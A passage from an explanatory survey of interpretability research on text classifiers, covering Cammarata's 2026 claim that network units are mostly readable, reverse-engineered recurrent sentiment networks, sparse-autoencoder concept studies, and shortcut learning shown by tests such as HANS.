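On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, who had moved from OpenAI to Goodfire, published an essay called "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". He had helped persuade the field that single units were hopelessly mixed, and he now thinks this was a mistake. The newsletter thezvi quotes his list of five reasons a unit might look mixed: bad tools, bad explanations, a network that learned poorly, "recursive generalization" and superposition. He thinks the first four account for nearly all the cases that people had attributed to superposition.

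Cammarata's main example is unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* describes how researchers first misread it. They had used an algorithm that generates an image to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Because InceptionV1's training pictures included many cats and dogs, the algorithm could raise the activation by adding whiskers and fur, and the researchers took these to be what the unit detected. Cammarata's team made the algorithm stay closer to the way real photographs activate the unit, and also looked at what lowered its activation. Fox faces, flames and the pointed fronts of cars raised it, and wheels, balls and round faces lowered it. Cammarata concluded that the unit detected V shapes.

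The main strength of this reading is that it makes predictions that can fail. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the unit also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Without such checks, an inventive reader could find something in common between almost any set of things. *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes a hypothetical unit that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy produces. To find out whether "made in Italy" is the unit's meaning or just a clever description of the list, one would have to test the unit on other Italian products and on similar products from elsewhere. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata qualified his claim slightly on 30 October, revising the essay to say that the unit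 does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

He reinterpreted a second well-known case in a similar way. In 2020 he and Olah had reported that InceptionV1 stored information about cars in units for dogs. His team traced the signals and cut connections, and found that these units respond to anything that faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. Later layers separate the cars from the dogs.

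He thinks a unit acquires related meanings as it learns, much as a branch grows smaller branches, and he calls this recursive generalization. One language model unit first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the unit mixed. Another unit responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and the translated Bengali also contained "pr".

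Cammarata also tested whether a shortage of units forces a network to mix concepts. He took an early layer of InceptionV1 with 480 units that dealt with curves, cut it to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the ten units was broader than before but still readable, whereas superposition should have mixed concepts within them. One, for example, covered curves and rings that ten separate units had previously detected at different angles.

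The result is a weak test of superposition. Storing several concepts in the same units works only if they rarely occur together, as the football example shows, and nearly every photograph contains many curves. Superposition would therefore have suited that layer poorly, even if the network uses it elsewhere. A better test would squeeze a layer that represents many rare, unrelated concepts.

Cammarata also found that features from a sparse autoencoder were several times broader than the original units, which suggests that the tool may have created some of the mixing it was meant to remove. Earlier work on the same network found that sparse autoencoders could split some mixed units into cleaner features, so the evidence conflicts.

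### What the percentages count

Much of the excitement came from a few striking figures, which measure different things.

| Network | What researchers examined | Standard | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 units | A short explanation captures over half the variance in the unit's activations | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A random sample of 500 units | The unit has one main meaning | About 70% |
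| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Unit poles | The pole has one main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Modern image networks, 2026 | Units in the last layer | The unit has a fairly clear explanation | 99–100% |

GPT-2 XL is an early OpenAI language model, and Qwen3-32B is a much larger one from Alibaba. A "pole" is one end of a unit's range, positive or negative. In network A, the sum inside h1 is g − n, so "good" pushes it toward the positive pole and "not" pushes it toward the negative pole. ReLU discards negative values, but units in many recent language models can pass them on, so both poles affect later layers.

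Counting poles can give a higher figure than counting units. If 90% of poles have one main job, then between 80% and 90% of units have one main job at each end, depending on how many of the other poles share a unit. Those units may still have two quite different jobs, one at the positive end and one at the negative end. In Qwen3-32B, about 7% of poles had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

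The two figures for GPT-2 XL are based on different standards. In the 2023 project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each unit, and the score measured how well activations predicted from the explanation matched the real ones. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that 5,203 units passed.

A unit can have one main meaning and still fail that test. Suppose that, out of 100 tokens, a unit has an activation of 10 on four, all of them "refund", an activation of 4 on thirty assorted others, and 0 on the rest. "Refund" describes the strong activations perfectly, but the best predictions based on it, 10 for "refund" and 1.25 for every other token, explain only 47% of the variance. The unit would have failed the test in 2023, although someone who looked mainly at its strongest activations would probably say that it had one main meaning.

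The sample of 500 randomly chosen units is large enough, since it leaves a figure of 70% uncertain by only about four points either way. The language models that write the explanations have also improved since 2023, so some of the rise is probably real progress in tools, as Cammarata claims. But measuring how much would require scoring the new explanations by the old method. *thezvi* makes the same point about the jump from 1.7% to 90%, which also compares two different models. Head Topics adds that the Qwen figures depend on the thresholds used. Cammarata called that audit preliminary and left the details of the language model experiments to a companion paper.

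### How much of an advance it is

Some readers were very enthusiastic. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that people might remember the work as a major moment in scientific history. Most interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks Cammarata defines a unit with a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look mixed to him.

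The "do it yourself" unit shows why this disagreement matters. Knowing how its meanings are related makes the unit less mysterious, but a classifier that uses it to file messages under "home improvement" might still misfile a message from a customer complaining that support staff told her to do it herself. To anticipate that mistake, researchers have to know the unit's secondary meaning as well as its main one. If they count the unit as understood because they know its main meaning, the percentage of units counted as understood will overstate how well they can predict what the network does.

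*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that didn't make the underlying problems any easier. It also says that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a person can label most of a network's units and still understand very little of how they work together. *thezvi* considers the essay an important update about how networks form concepts, but not evidence that researchers will soon be able to read them in full.

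### From readable units to predictable behaviour

Even if Cammarata is right that nearly every unit has a meaning people can state, they might still be unable to predict what the network will do. In network B, k1 counts how many of the words "bad" and "not" are present, and k2 is active only if both are. These descriptions are complete, but the label also depends on the weights that connect the units to the score. With the actual weights, "not bad" scores 0.5 and is positive. If the weight from k2 were 1 instead of 2, both units would keep the same meanings, but "not bad" would score −0.5 and be negative.

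Here a reader can also look at the weights, see that B ignores "good", and predict that the word won't affect B's labels on new texts. This gets harder as the network gets more units. In the complexity proofs, every unit has a clear meaning, such as "and" or "not", but predicting the network's labels can still be infeasible.

Nanda illustrates the problem with a unit for pointed objects that, when a unit for socks is also active, takes part in something quite different, such as a plan to take over the world. BERT has about 37,000 units in the ordinary blocks of its 12 layers, which makes about 680 million pairs, not counting larger groups. Most pairs won't matter, but descriptions of single units don't show which ones do.

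Nanda also doubts that anyone could guarantee a reading had missed nothing. In a network with a million units, 2–4% of poles would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles that nobody understands. Small errors in the other descriptions can matter too, because a classifier's score adds up many contributions. If the descriptions of 1,000 active units are each off by 0.01 in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically off by about 0.3. If the errors are all in the same direction on some unusual text, the total is off by 10, which could easily reverse the label, so someone trying to get spam past a filter would look for such texts.

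Besides ordinary units, a network like BERT or a language model also uses attention. Each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers called the "residual stream". Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that the blocks of units are already fairly tractable, but he expects attention and the residual stream to need different tools.

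Cammarata agrees that connections matter. He has come to think of units less as nouns and more as "control flow", so he finds it more useful to ask what a unit lets through and what it keeps out. He also expects units to get easier to interpret as more of them are understood, much as each answer in a crossword limits the others. For example, if researchers think a unit detects requests for refunds, they can check whether units for "money" and "back" feed into it and whether units concerned with complaints receive its output. Such checks would catch many wrong labels, and AI agents could do them on a scale that people can't. He adds that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that idea highly speculative.

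Researchers could test whether readable units make a classifier's behaviour predictable by giving people descriptions of its units and connections and asking them to predict its labels on new texts without running it. The published percentages measure only the share of units, or poles, that someone can describe.

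## What has been read out of neural text classifiers so far

The clearest success so far in reading a trained text classifier didn't depend on finding a meaning for each unit. It comes from *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019), which studied recurrent networks, widely used for text before encoders such as BERT. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates in full after each word.

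The researchers trained four kinds of recurrent network to label reviews positive or negative. Three kinds (the LSTM, the GRU and the update gate network) have gates, which control how much of the old state the network keeps after each word. The fourth is a plain network without gates. The training texts were 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 reviews from Yelp, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The researchers could not interpret a typical unit from a graph of its activations over time, so they studied how the hidden state moved as a whole.

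### A running total

The network computes each hidden state from the one before it and the current word:

h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t))

Here h(t) is the hidden state after word t, x(t) is the vector for that word, and F is the update the network has learned. After the last word, the network multiplies each number in the hidden state by a "readout" weight and adds the results to get a score. The label depends on whether the score is above or below zero.

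A hidden state with hundreds of numbers is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The researchers ran 1,000 test reviews through an LSTM trained on Yelp and recorded every hidden state. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these points were most spread out. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance. In an untrained network, the points were spread over many more directions, so the pattern came from training and not just from the texts.

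To find out what the network stored in so few dimensions, the researchers looked for fixed points. These are states that hardly change when the next input is blank. They searched for them by minimising

q = (1/N) × ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

which is the average squared change in the N numbers of the hidden state after one blank input. The search resembles training, but it adjusts the state and leaves the weights alone. The researchers started it from many states that the network visits on real reviews and accepted any result with q below 10⁻⁸.

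They found about 500 fixed points for each type of network. A network that remembered only "positive so far" or "negative so far" would need just two. The points lay along a nearly straight line that pointed in roughly the same direction as the readout weights. The network can therefore rest almost anywhere on the line, and its position gives the score so far. Without input, nearby states move to the line within a few steps, so researchers call it a "line attractor".

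The next question was what moves the state along the line. F is too complicated to analyse directly, but close to a fixed point a linear formula approximates it:

Δh(t) = J_rec × Δh(t−1) + J_inp × x(t)

Δh is the distance from the fixed point. J_rec is a table that shows how much a small change in each number of the old state changes each number of the new one, and J_inp does the same for the word's vector. In this approximation, each word contributes separately to the final state, and the contributions add up.

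How long a contribution lasts depends on its direction. In certain directions (the eigenvectors of J_rec), each further word multiplies the contribution by a fixed factor λ, so k words multiply it by λᵏ. The time constant, |1/ln|λ||, is the number of words it takes for the contribution to shrink to about 37% of its original size. Most directions had a time constant of only a few words, but the slowest had one of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100. After about 175 words, the average length of a Yelp review, 84% of the first word's contribution in the slowest direction is left, compared with 17% in a direction with a time constant of 100.

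The slowest direction runs along the line of fixed points. Positive words such as "amazing" push the state one way along it, negative words such as "horrible" push it the other way, and neutral words barely move it. In a simplified form, the network computes

new total = 0.999 × old total + value of the word

If "great" adds 1 to a running total, "terrible" subtracts 1.5 and other words add nothing, "great food, terrible service, great view" ends at about 0.5, which is positive. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found this mechanism in nearly every combination of network and data set. One exception was a plain network trained on Yelp, whose state oscillated.

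This explains in outline how the network works, but it can't replace the network. The linear formula predicts the next state with an error of about 10%. These errors build up over a whole review, and a classifier that uses only the formula is much less accurate than the LSTM. A linear classifier trained directly on the reviews is only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM, so the problem is the approximation rather than a lack of power in linear models.

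The networks were also a favourable case for interpretation, because most were barely more accurate than a classifier that counts words. The table gives the percentage of test reviews each classified correctly.

| Classifier | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 93.37 | 88.53 | 79.74 |
| Plain network | 92.96 | 87.08 | 78.09 |
| Update gate network | 95.67 | 87.96 | 77.74 |
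| GRU | 95.84 | 86.86 | 80.25 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 86.93 | 80.09 |

On IMDB the word-count model beat all four networks. It is not very surprising that a network no more accurate than a word-count model adds up word values. On Yelp the three gated networks had a real lead over the word-count model. Adding up word values cannot explain that lead, because a sum ignores word order. The researchers suspected that a mechanism they hadn't found was handling phrases such as "not bad".

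### How the networks handle "not"

Two of the researchers, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, found that mechanism a year later (*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, 2020). They first confirmed that word order mattered. When they shuffled the words of each Yelp review, accuracy fell by about four points, to around the level of the word-count model.

They then trained networks on an invented language with words worth between −2 and 2, a word like "extremely" that doubled the value of the next word, and a word like "not" that reversed the values of the next four. In the trained networks, words like "good" moved the hidden state along the line, and "not" pushed it off the line. While the state was off the line, words affected the score differently. The state then returned to the line, and words had their usual effect again.

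Nobody knew in advance which words would act this way in the GRU trained on Yelp, so the researchers measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed J_inp, the table that governs the effect of the next word. "Not", "never", "very" and "definitely" changed it a lot, as expected, and so did "zero", "two", "worst" and "poisoning". Numbers make sense because reviewers write "zero stars" and "five stars", but someone listing negations by hand could easily have missed them.

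Nearly all the pushes off the line lay in a single plane, with two directions accounting for 96.2% of their variance. Their effects faded with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. To check that the network relied on this plane, the researchers removed the part of the network's state that lay in it after every word. The network then stopped handling words like "not" and "extremely" properly but still added up the values of the other words. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the computation and saw the effect they had predicted.

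They also found two unexpected effects. The opening words of a review count for more because the network's starting state is off the line, in a position similar to the one "extremely" leads to. When the researchers moved the starting state out of the plane, the network got 68 more test reviews wrong, a drop of 0.17 points. Closing words also count for more, because part of a word's effect on the score fades over about 50 words, and the review ends before the effect of the last words has faded. Adding 50 blank tokens to the end of every review reduced the number of correct labels by another 20.

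The researchers then built what they had learned into a word-count model. In a simplified version,

score = sum over all words of [β(word) + m × β′(word)] + c

where β is the word's ordinary weight, β′ is an extra weight that applies after a modifier such as "not", and m is the strength of the modifier at that point, which fades with each word. This is enough to sort the four short reviews. Let "good" have β = 1 and β′ = −2, let "bad" have β = −1 and β′ = 2, and let m be 1 for the word right after "not". "Good" and "not bad" then score 1, and "bad" and "not good" score −1. If m fades with a time constant of 4.3 words, "not very good" scores about −0.6, which is still negative. But "not, as I had hoped, good" scores about 0.2, so the model would wrongly label it positive.

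The full model had 400 modifiers and three extra weights for each word. The table gives the model's accuracy as the researchers added parts, with two networks for comparison.

| Classifier | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 93.57 | 89.47 |
| With modifiers, but no extra weights | 94.76 | 89.90 |
| With modifiers and extra weights | 95.40 | 90.68 |
| With effects for the beginning and end as well | 95.63 | 90.75 |
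| GRU | 95.84 | 89.63 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 91.59 |

On Yelp the full model recovered 2.06 of the 2.27 points between the word-count model and the GRU, or about 90%. On IMDB it beat the GRU but recovered only about 60% of the LSTM's lead. Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the model and the network label the same reviews correctly. The comparison also lacks a linear classifier with word-pair features, which could learn "not bad" without anyone studying a network.

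Still, this is a good example of what reading a network can achieve. The researchers found a mechanism, disabled it with the expected result, and used it to build a simpler classifier that was nearly as accurate on Yelp. A person could check its labels by adding up the words' contributions, which Rudin would presumably prefer to an explanation of the GRU.

### From two labels to several

With more than two labels, a single running total isn't enough. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks to sort news articles into three topics. The hidden states lay close to a flat triangle with a topic at each corner. The researchers had expected three totals, one per topic, but two numbers are enough because the label depends only on which topic is ahead, and adding the same amount to all three totals doesn't change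 that. Words such as "football" move the state towards the "sports" corner, and most words hardly move it.

Four topics gave a tetrahedron, which has three dimensions. In invented languages with up to ten labels, the number of dimensions was one less than the number of labels, as this reasoning predicts.

The networks' states formed different shapes for other tasks. In networks that predicted star ratings from one to five, the states lay in a plane. One direction roughly represented how positive a review was, and the other how strongly worded it was. "Horrible" therefore had a different effect from several uses of "poor", and "okay" counted as evidence for three stars. When a text could have either, both or neither of the labels "admiration" and "approval", the states filled a square, because the network had to represent two independent answers.

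Aitken and colleagues could predict these shapes without looking inside the networks. They counted how often each word occurred with each label and used singular value decomposition to find how many independent directions the counts varied in. For star ratings, two directions accounted for more than 95% of the variance, which matches the plane.

This partly explains why training produces the computation it does. But the match isn't automatic. A strong penalty on large weights during training can reduce the number of dimensions, and the expected square appeared only after the researchers balanced the emotion data.

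### Why a classifier fails on rare labels

Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, applied the same methods to classifiers that work out what a user wants from a voice assistant or an airline's information service. They started with SNIPS, a set of commands divided about equally among seven intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. As a network reads a command, its hidden state moves away from the starting point and ends in one of seven clusters, one for each intent.

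Seven labels should require six dimensions by the earlier rule, but some networks used only four or five. The researchers also found a few separate fixed points instead of a continuous surface of them, and one GRU with 16 units had only three stable fixed points for its seven intents. A mechanism found in one task may therefore not carry over to another, even in the same type of network.

The second data set, ATIS, consists of questions about air travel, and almost 74% of them have the intent "flight". A GRU with 64 units got 93.7% of the test questions right, but always answering "flight" would have gotten 71% right.

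The researchers used two measures to explain which intents failed. Separation is high if the final states for an intent form their own cluster. Alignment is high if the readout weights for that intent point towards the cluster's centre. Both have a maximum of 1. The table compares them with each intent's F1 score, which macro-F1 averages over classes.

| Intent | Training questions | Test questions | F1 | Separation | Alignment |
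|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 3,666 | 632 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Flight number | 12 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Aircraft | 81 | 9 | 0.71 | −0.13 | 0.91 |
| Meal | 6 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.38 |
| Quantity | 51 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The network does badly on both "flight number" and "meal", apparently for different reasons, which a test score alone would not show. It groups questions about flight numbers together, but the readout weights don't point towards that group. It doesn't group questions about meals at all. If this diagnosis is right, retraining only the readout weights might fix "flight number", while "meal" would need more training examples.

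The evidence for the diagnosis is weak. Most rare intents have fewer than 20 test questions, and the classifier does poorly on "quantity" even though that intent scores well on both separation and alignment. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues also needed the correct labels to measure these, so the method explains known failures but doesn't predict new ones.

### Concepts inside transformers

Most current text classifiers are transformers, attention-based networks that include BERT and large language models. Transformers don't carry a single state from word to word, so researchers have mostly studied them with sparse autoencoders.

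Kerrigan and colleagues did this for the BERT news classifier described earlier. Their autoencoder rewrites the 768 activations for each token as 6,144 features, of which only eight can be active at once. Some features were easy to name. One was active on sports statistics, another on Nintendo game systems and a third on discussion of hostages.

There are too many features (6,144) to inspect one by one, so the researchers built a tool that ranks them by the classifier's mistakes. For each feature, it collects the articles in which at least one token activates the feature and compares the predicted labels with the correct ones. A developer who wants to know why the classifier labels science articles "business" can ask for the features that most often occur with that mistake.

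The researchers acknowledge that a feature can occur with a mistake without causing it. Suppose the classifier misfiles articles about technology companies because of the word "shares". A feature for company names would also be active in those articles and would rank highly, even if it had no effect on the label.

Five doctoral students who work on interpretability each spent 30 minutes exploring the classifier with the tool. They liked the rankings but had trouble confirming what the features meant. The tool showed a few words around the token that activated a feature most strongly. When a student copied those words into a test box, the feature didn't always respond the same way, because its activation could depend on parts of the article that the tool hadn't shown. For some features linked to many errors, the students couldn't tell whether the classifier or the "correct" label was wrong.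 Some features had no clear meaning.

The names were also less reliable when a feature was only weakly active. One feature responded most strongly to nuclear weapons, but more weakly to international conflict in general. Another responded most strongly to the Space Shuttle, but also weakly to the word "shuttled" in a text unrelated to space.

To find out whether a concept affects the label, researchers have to remove it and see whether the label changes. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, did this for seven networks, from BERT to a version of Llama with 8 billion weights. They tested each on four tasks: news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and the sentiment of tweets. Their method, ClassifSAE, trains a sparse autoencoder together with a small classifier that has to reproduce the network's labels from a limited set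 of features. This pushes the features that matter for the task into that set.

Researchers reduced each network's representation of a text to 20 concepts, then had the network compute its label from those concepts alone. The label stayed the same for 96–98% of texts. Removing one concept from the representations where it was active changed the label in about 10% of cases for BERT and 18% for Llama, so the concepts do affect the labels.

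The 96–98% figure is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. The concepts come from near the end of each network, where the label is almost determined. By the reasoning that gave the triangle and tetrahedron, three numbers are enough to distinguish four news topics at that point, so 20 concepts are more than enough. An older statistical method, independent component analysis, preserved 99.5% of BERT's labels with 20 components that were active on every text and had almost no coherent meaning.

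HI-Concept, a rival method, found more influential concepts, whose removal changed BERT's label in about 30% of cases, but the texts that activated each concept had less in common. The quantities that most affect the network's label may not always correspond to ideas people have names for. Le Bail and colleagues add that few methods yet connect such concepts both to the words of the text and to the label.

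### Turning a network into a readable classifier

Another option is to use the features themselves as the classifier. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* to tell whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. Universities and employers use such detectors, and people whose work a detector flags have good reason to ask why.

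The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2, a language model with about 2 billion weights, as a detector and trained sparse autoencoders on four of its layers. They then screened the features:

1. A language model looked at ten documents that activated a feature to different degrees, or not at all, and described the feature in at most 20 words.
2. Using only this description, the model estimated how strongly the feature would be active in 50 documents.
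3. The researchers kept the feature only if the estimates had a correlation above 0.7 with the real activations.
4. They trained a logistic regression on the features that were left, using each feature's highest activation in the document.

This screening addresses the doctoral students' problem, because a description has to predict a feature's activations before anyone relies on it. For any text, the classifier can then list the features that contributed most to its score, with their descriptions.

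This classifier had an F1 score of 96.8 on texts like the training data, compared with 98.0 for the original detector and 77.9 for a linear classifier that used hand-picked features of style and grammar. On one set of texts from other sources, the original detector's score fell to 75.2 and the readable version's to 75.4, so making the computation easier to read did not make it more reliable.

The readable version usually did worse than the original when false alarms were limited. With the limit set at 5% of human texts, the original caught 74.9% of the AI texts in the RAID benchmark and the readable version caught 64.5%. This matters if a false alarm can lead to an accusation of cheating.

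Dugan and colleagues also built a version from a Gemma 2 model that had not been fine-tuned as a detector. It scored 92.2 on the texts where the other two scored about 75. But it is a new classifier, so its features don't show what the fine-tuned detector does. The version based on the detector is also a separate model. The two may label individual texts differently even if their overall scores are similar, so the version's explanations apply to its own labels and not necessarily to the detector's. People could avoid this problem by using the readable version instead of the detector. They would then know which described features led to a label, though a large network would still compute those features.

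### Predicting mistakes from the inside

If people understand how a network gets its answers, they should be able to tell when it is about to go wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Their five tasks were not text classification in the usual sense, but one comes close, because it is a yes-or-no question about whether an item's price lies between two limits.

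The correct algorithm for this task is simple. It compares the price with the lower and upper limits and answers yes if the price passes both comparisons. To find where the network stores the result of a comparison, researchers copy part of its activations from one question to another. Suppose the first question is whether $5 is between $3 and $8, and the second is whether $5 is between $6 and $9. In the second question, the price is below the lower limit, so copying the activations that store this result into the first question should change the answer from yes to no. Researchers search for the part of the activations where such swaps most reliably have the expected effect.

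Huang and colleagues then used these locations to predict mistakes. They took the result the network stored there for a new question and copied it into the network's computation on several questions it had already answered correctly. If the resulting answers matched what the algorithm would give, the network had probably computed the result properly, and its answer to the new question was likely to be right.

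They compared the new method with simpler predictors, such as the network's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its own answer. They scored each predictor from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. When they wrote the prices in a different currency, the network's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. Its confidence then scored 0.63 at predicting its mistakes, and the new method scored 0.86. When they changed the language in a task about which of two people a sentence refers to, confidence scored 0.77 and the new method scored almost 1. The new method was best in eight of ten such tests and beat earlier methods by an average of 13.84%.

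The methods based on known mechanisms did less well where the researchers knew less about the algorithm. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to algebra, they could specify only the step of choosing an option. On ordinary MMLU questions, these methods were no better than the network's confidence.

Most text classification is more like MMLU than the price task, because nobody has a formula for the right label. Researchers could still look for parts of the task they can specify, such as how "not" affects the next few words, and check whether the network handles those parts correctly.

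### What the readings answer

The table sets out what each kind of reading required and how far it revealed the what, the how and the why.

| Reading | What it required | What | How | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks, reviews | One running state and a task close to counting words | General tendencies, not each label | Mostly | Which words and modifiers moved the score |
| Recurrent networks, several labels | Word counts for each label | General tendencies | In outline | Partly, from the training data |
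| Recurrent networks, intents | Small networks and correct labels for the test questions | No | In outline | Tentatively, for some failures |
| BERT, news topics | A second network and people to interpret its features | No | No | Only hints, from correlations |
| Seven networks, 20 concepts | A second network trained to copy the labels | On familiar texts, but only by running the network | Only the last steps | Partly, by removing concepts |
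| AI text detector | A large network and a language model to describe its features | Similar overall scores, not each label | Only for the replacement | Only for the replacement |
| Llama 3, five other tasks | A known algorithm for at least part of the task | Whether an answer is likely to be right | Where the algorithm is known | Not directly |

The most complete readings come from small recurrent networks, on a task where word counts already work well. For transformers, researchers can name many of the concepts involved and show that some affect the label, but they have not traced the computation from the words to the label as they did for "not" in the GRU. Researchers also judged their readings by accuracy, variance or changed labels, none of which measures how well a person could use a reading to predict new labels.

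## Whether a good test score shows what a classifier will do on new text

Nobody can yet work out from a large network's weights how it will label new texts, so the people who use one mostly rely on its test score. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, distinguishes two error rates:

R_bench = expected share of wrong labels on texts like those in the collection
R_dep = expected share of wrong labels on the texts that people will give the classifier in use

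A held-out test estimates R_bench. It estimates R_dep only if the new text is like the test text, which Breiman assumed. Adding test texts from the same collection makes the estimate of R_bench more precise but doesn't show how much R_dep differs from R_bench.

Classifiers with equal scores can also behave differently. Networks A and B, for example, label the four short reviews identically but disagree about other texts. In practice, the usual cause is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but isn't what the task is about. Developers normally split one collection at random, for example into 80% training texts and 20% test texts. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a paper on fake news and sarcasm detection, points out that such a test can't detect a shortcut, because the shortcut is equally common in both parts. Shortcuts are one reason Schlegel and colleagues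 don't accept a high benchmark score as proof that a classifier has solved its task.

### Clues in the data

The best-studied shortcuts come from natural language inference. The classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise ("entailment"), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). This should be impossible without the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis. It correctly labeled 67.0% of the test examples in SNLI, a standard collection, and 53.9% in the more varied MultiNLI (or MNLI). Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3% and 35.4%.

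The clues came from how researchers built the collections. They gave paid workers a premise and asked for one hypothesis of each kind, and the workers found quick ways to write them. To contradict a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one wrote that she was not taking money for them. Negation became a sign of contradiction. Added reasons, such as wanting to provide for a family, became a sign of "neutral", and general words such as "animal" a sign of entailment. Length was also a clue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral. These clues, called annotation artefacts, are still in the data. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model associated contradiction most strongly with the words "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

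To see whether full classifiers benefited from these clues, Gururangan and colleagues called a test example "easy" if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" if it got it wrong. The best of three networks that read both sentences got 93.4% of the easy SNLI examples right and 72.7% of the hard ones. On MultiNLI it got 87.6% and 64.1%. The gap suggests that the overall scores overstated the networks' ability, but the easy examples may be easier for other reasons too. A classifier that used only the same clues would have got every hard example wrong, so these networks had learned a good deal more than those clues.

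Having language models write the examples doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in datasets written by three language models. Hypothesis-only classifiers trained on one model's examples also did much better on another model's examples than on the human-written SNLI, so the models may produce similar patterns.

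### Tests built to break a shortcut

An audit of the data shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a particular classifier takes it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that classifiers treat a hypothesis as following from a premise whenever the premise contains all its words, and they tested this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. The shortcut gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer for the same hypothesis when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

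Of the 392,702 training examples in MNLI, 2,158 support this rule and 261 contradict it. If a test set has the same mix, a classifier that gets every contradicting example wrong loses less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. An ordinary test score is therefore almost useless for detecting this fault.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 examples of each. The rule gives the right answer for half of the examples. They tested four classifiers trained on MNLI, including BERT. All four were nearly perfect where the rule was right, but mostly scored below 10% where it was wrong, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 84.1% on the ordinary MNLI test, but got none of the examples right that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". The task was reasonable, since three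 linguists averaged 97% on a sample. Crowd workers averaged only 76%, but did about equally well whether the rule was right or wrong.

The researchers then added 30,000 new examples from the same templates to the training data and retrained the classifiers. Most now did very well on HANS. BERT's score on the ordinary test barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%, so anyone comparing only those scores would have missed both the original fault and the improvement.

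The repair did not always extend to sentence types missing from the added examples. BERT handled some new types, such as sentences that open with "certainly" or "probably". But it got 0% on passive sentences where the hypothesis does follow. In the added examples, the hypothesis never followed from a passive sentence, so BERT seems to have replaced its old shortcut with one that rejects the hypothesis when the sentence is passive.

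Similar networks can also differ in the shortcuts they use. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), BERT averaged about 52% on HANS, while RoBERTa, the same kind of encoder with stronger pretraining, averaged about 74%. But the older weakness persists in some fine-tuned models. Those in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) labelled 94.7% of HANS examples "entailment", when only half are.

### A fake news detector that recognised the publisher

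Verma looked for shortcuts in a popular collection of genuine and fake news. Researchers routinely report accuracy of 98% or more on this collection. The 21,417 genuine articles all came from the news agency Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising the publisher.

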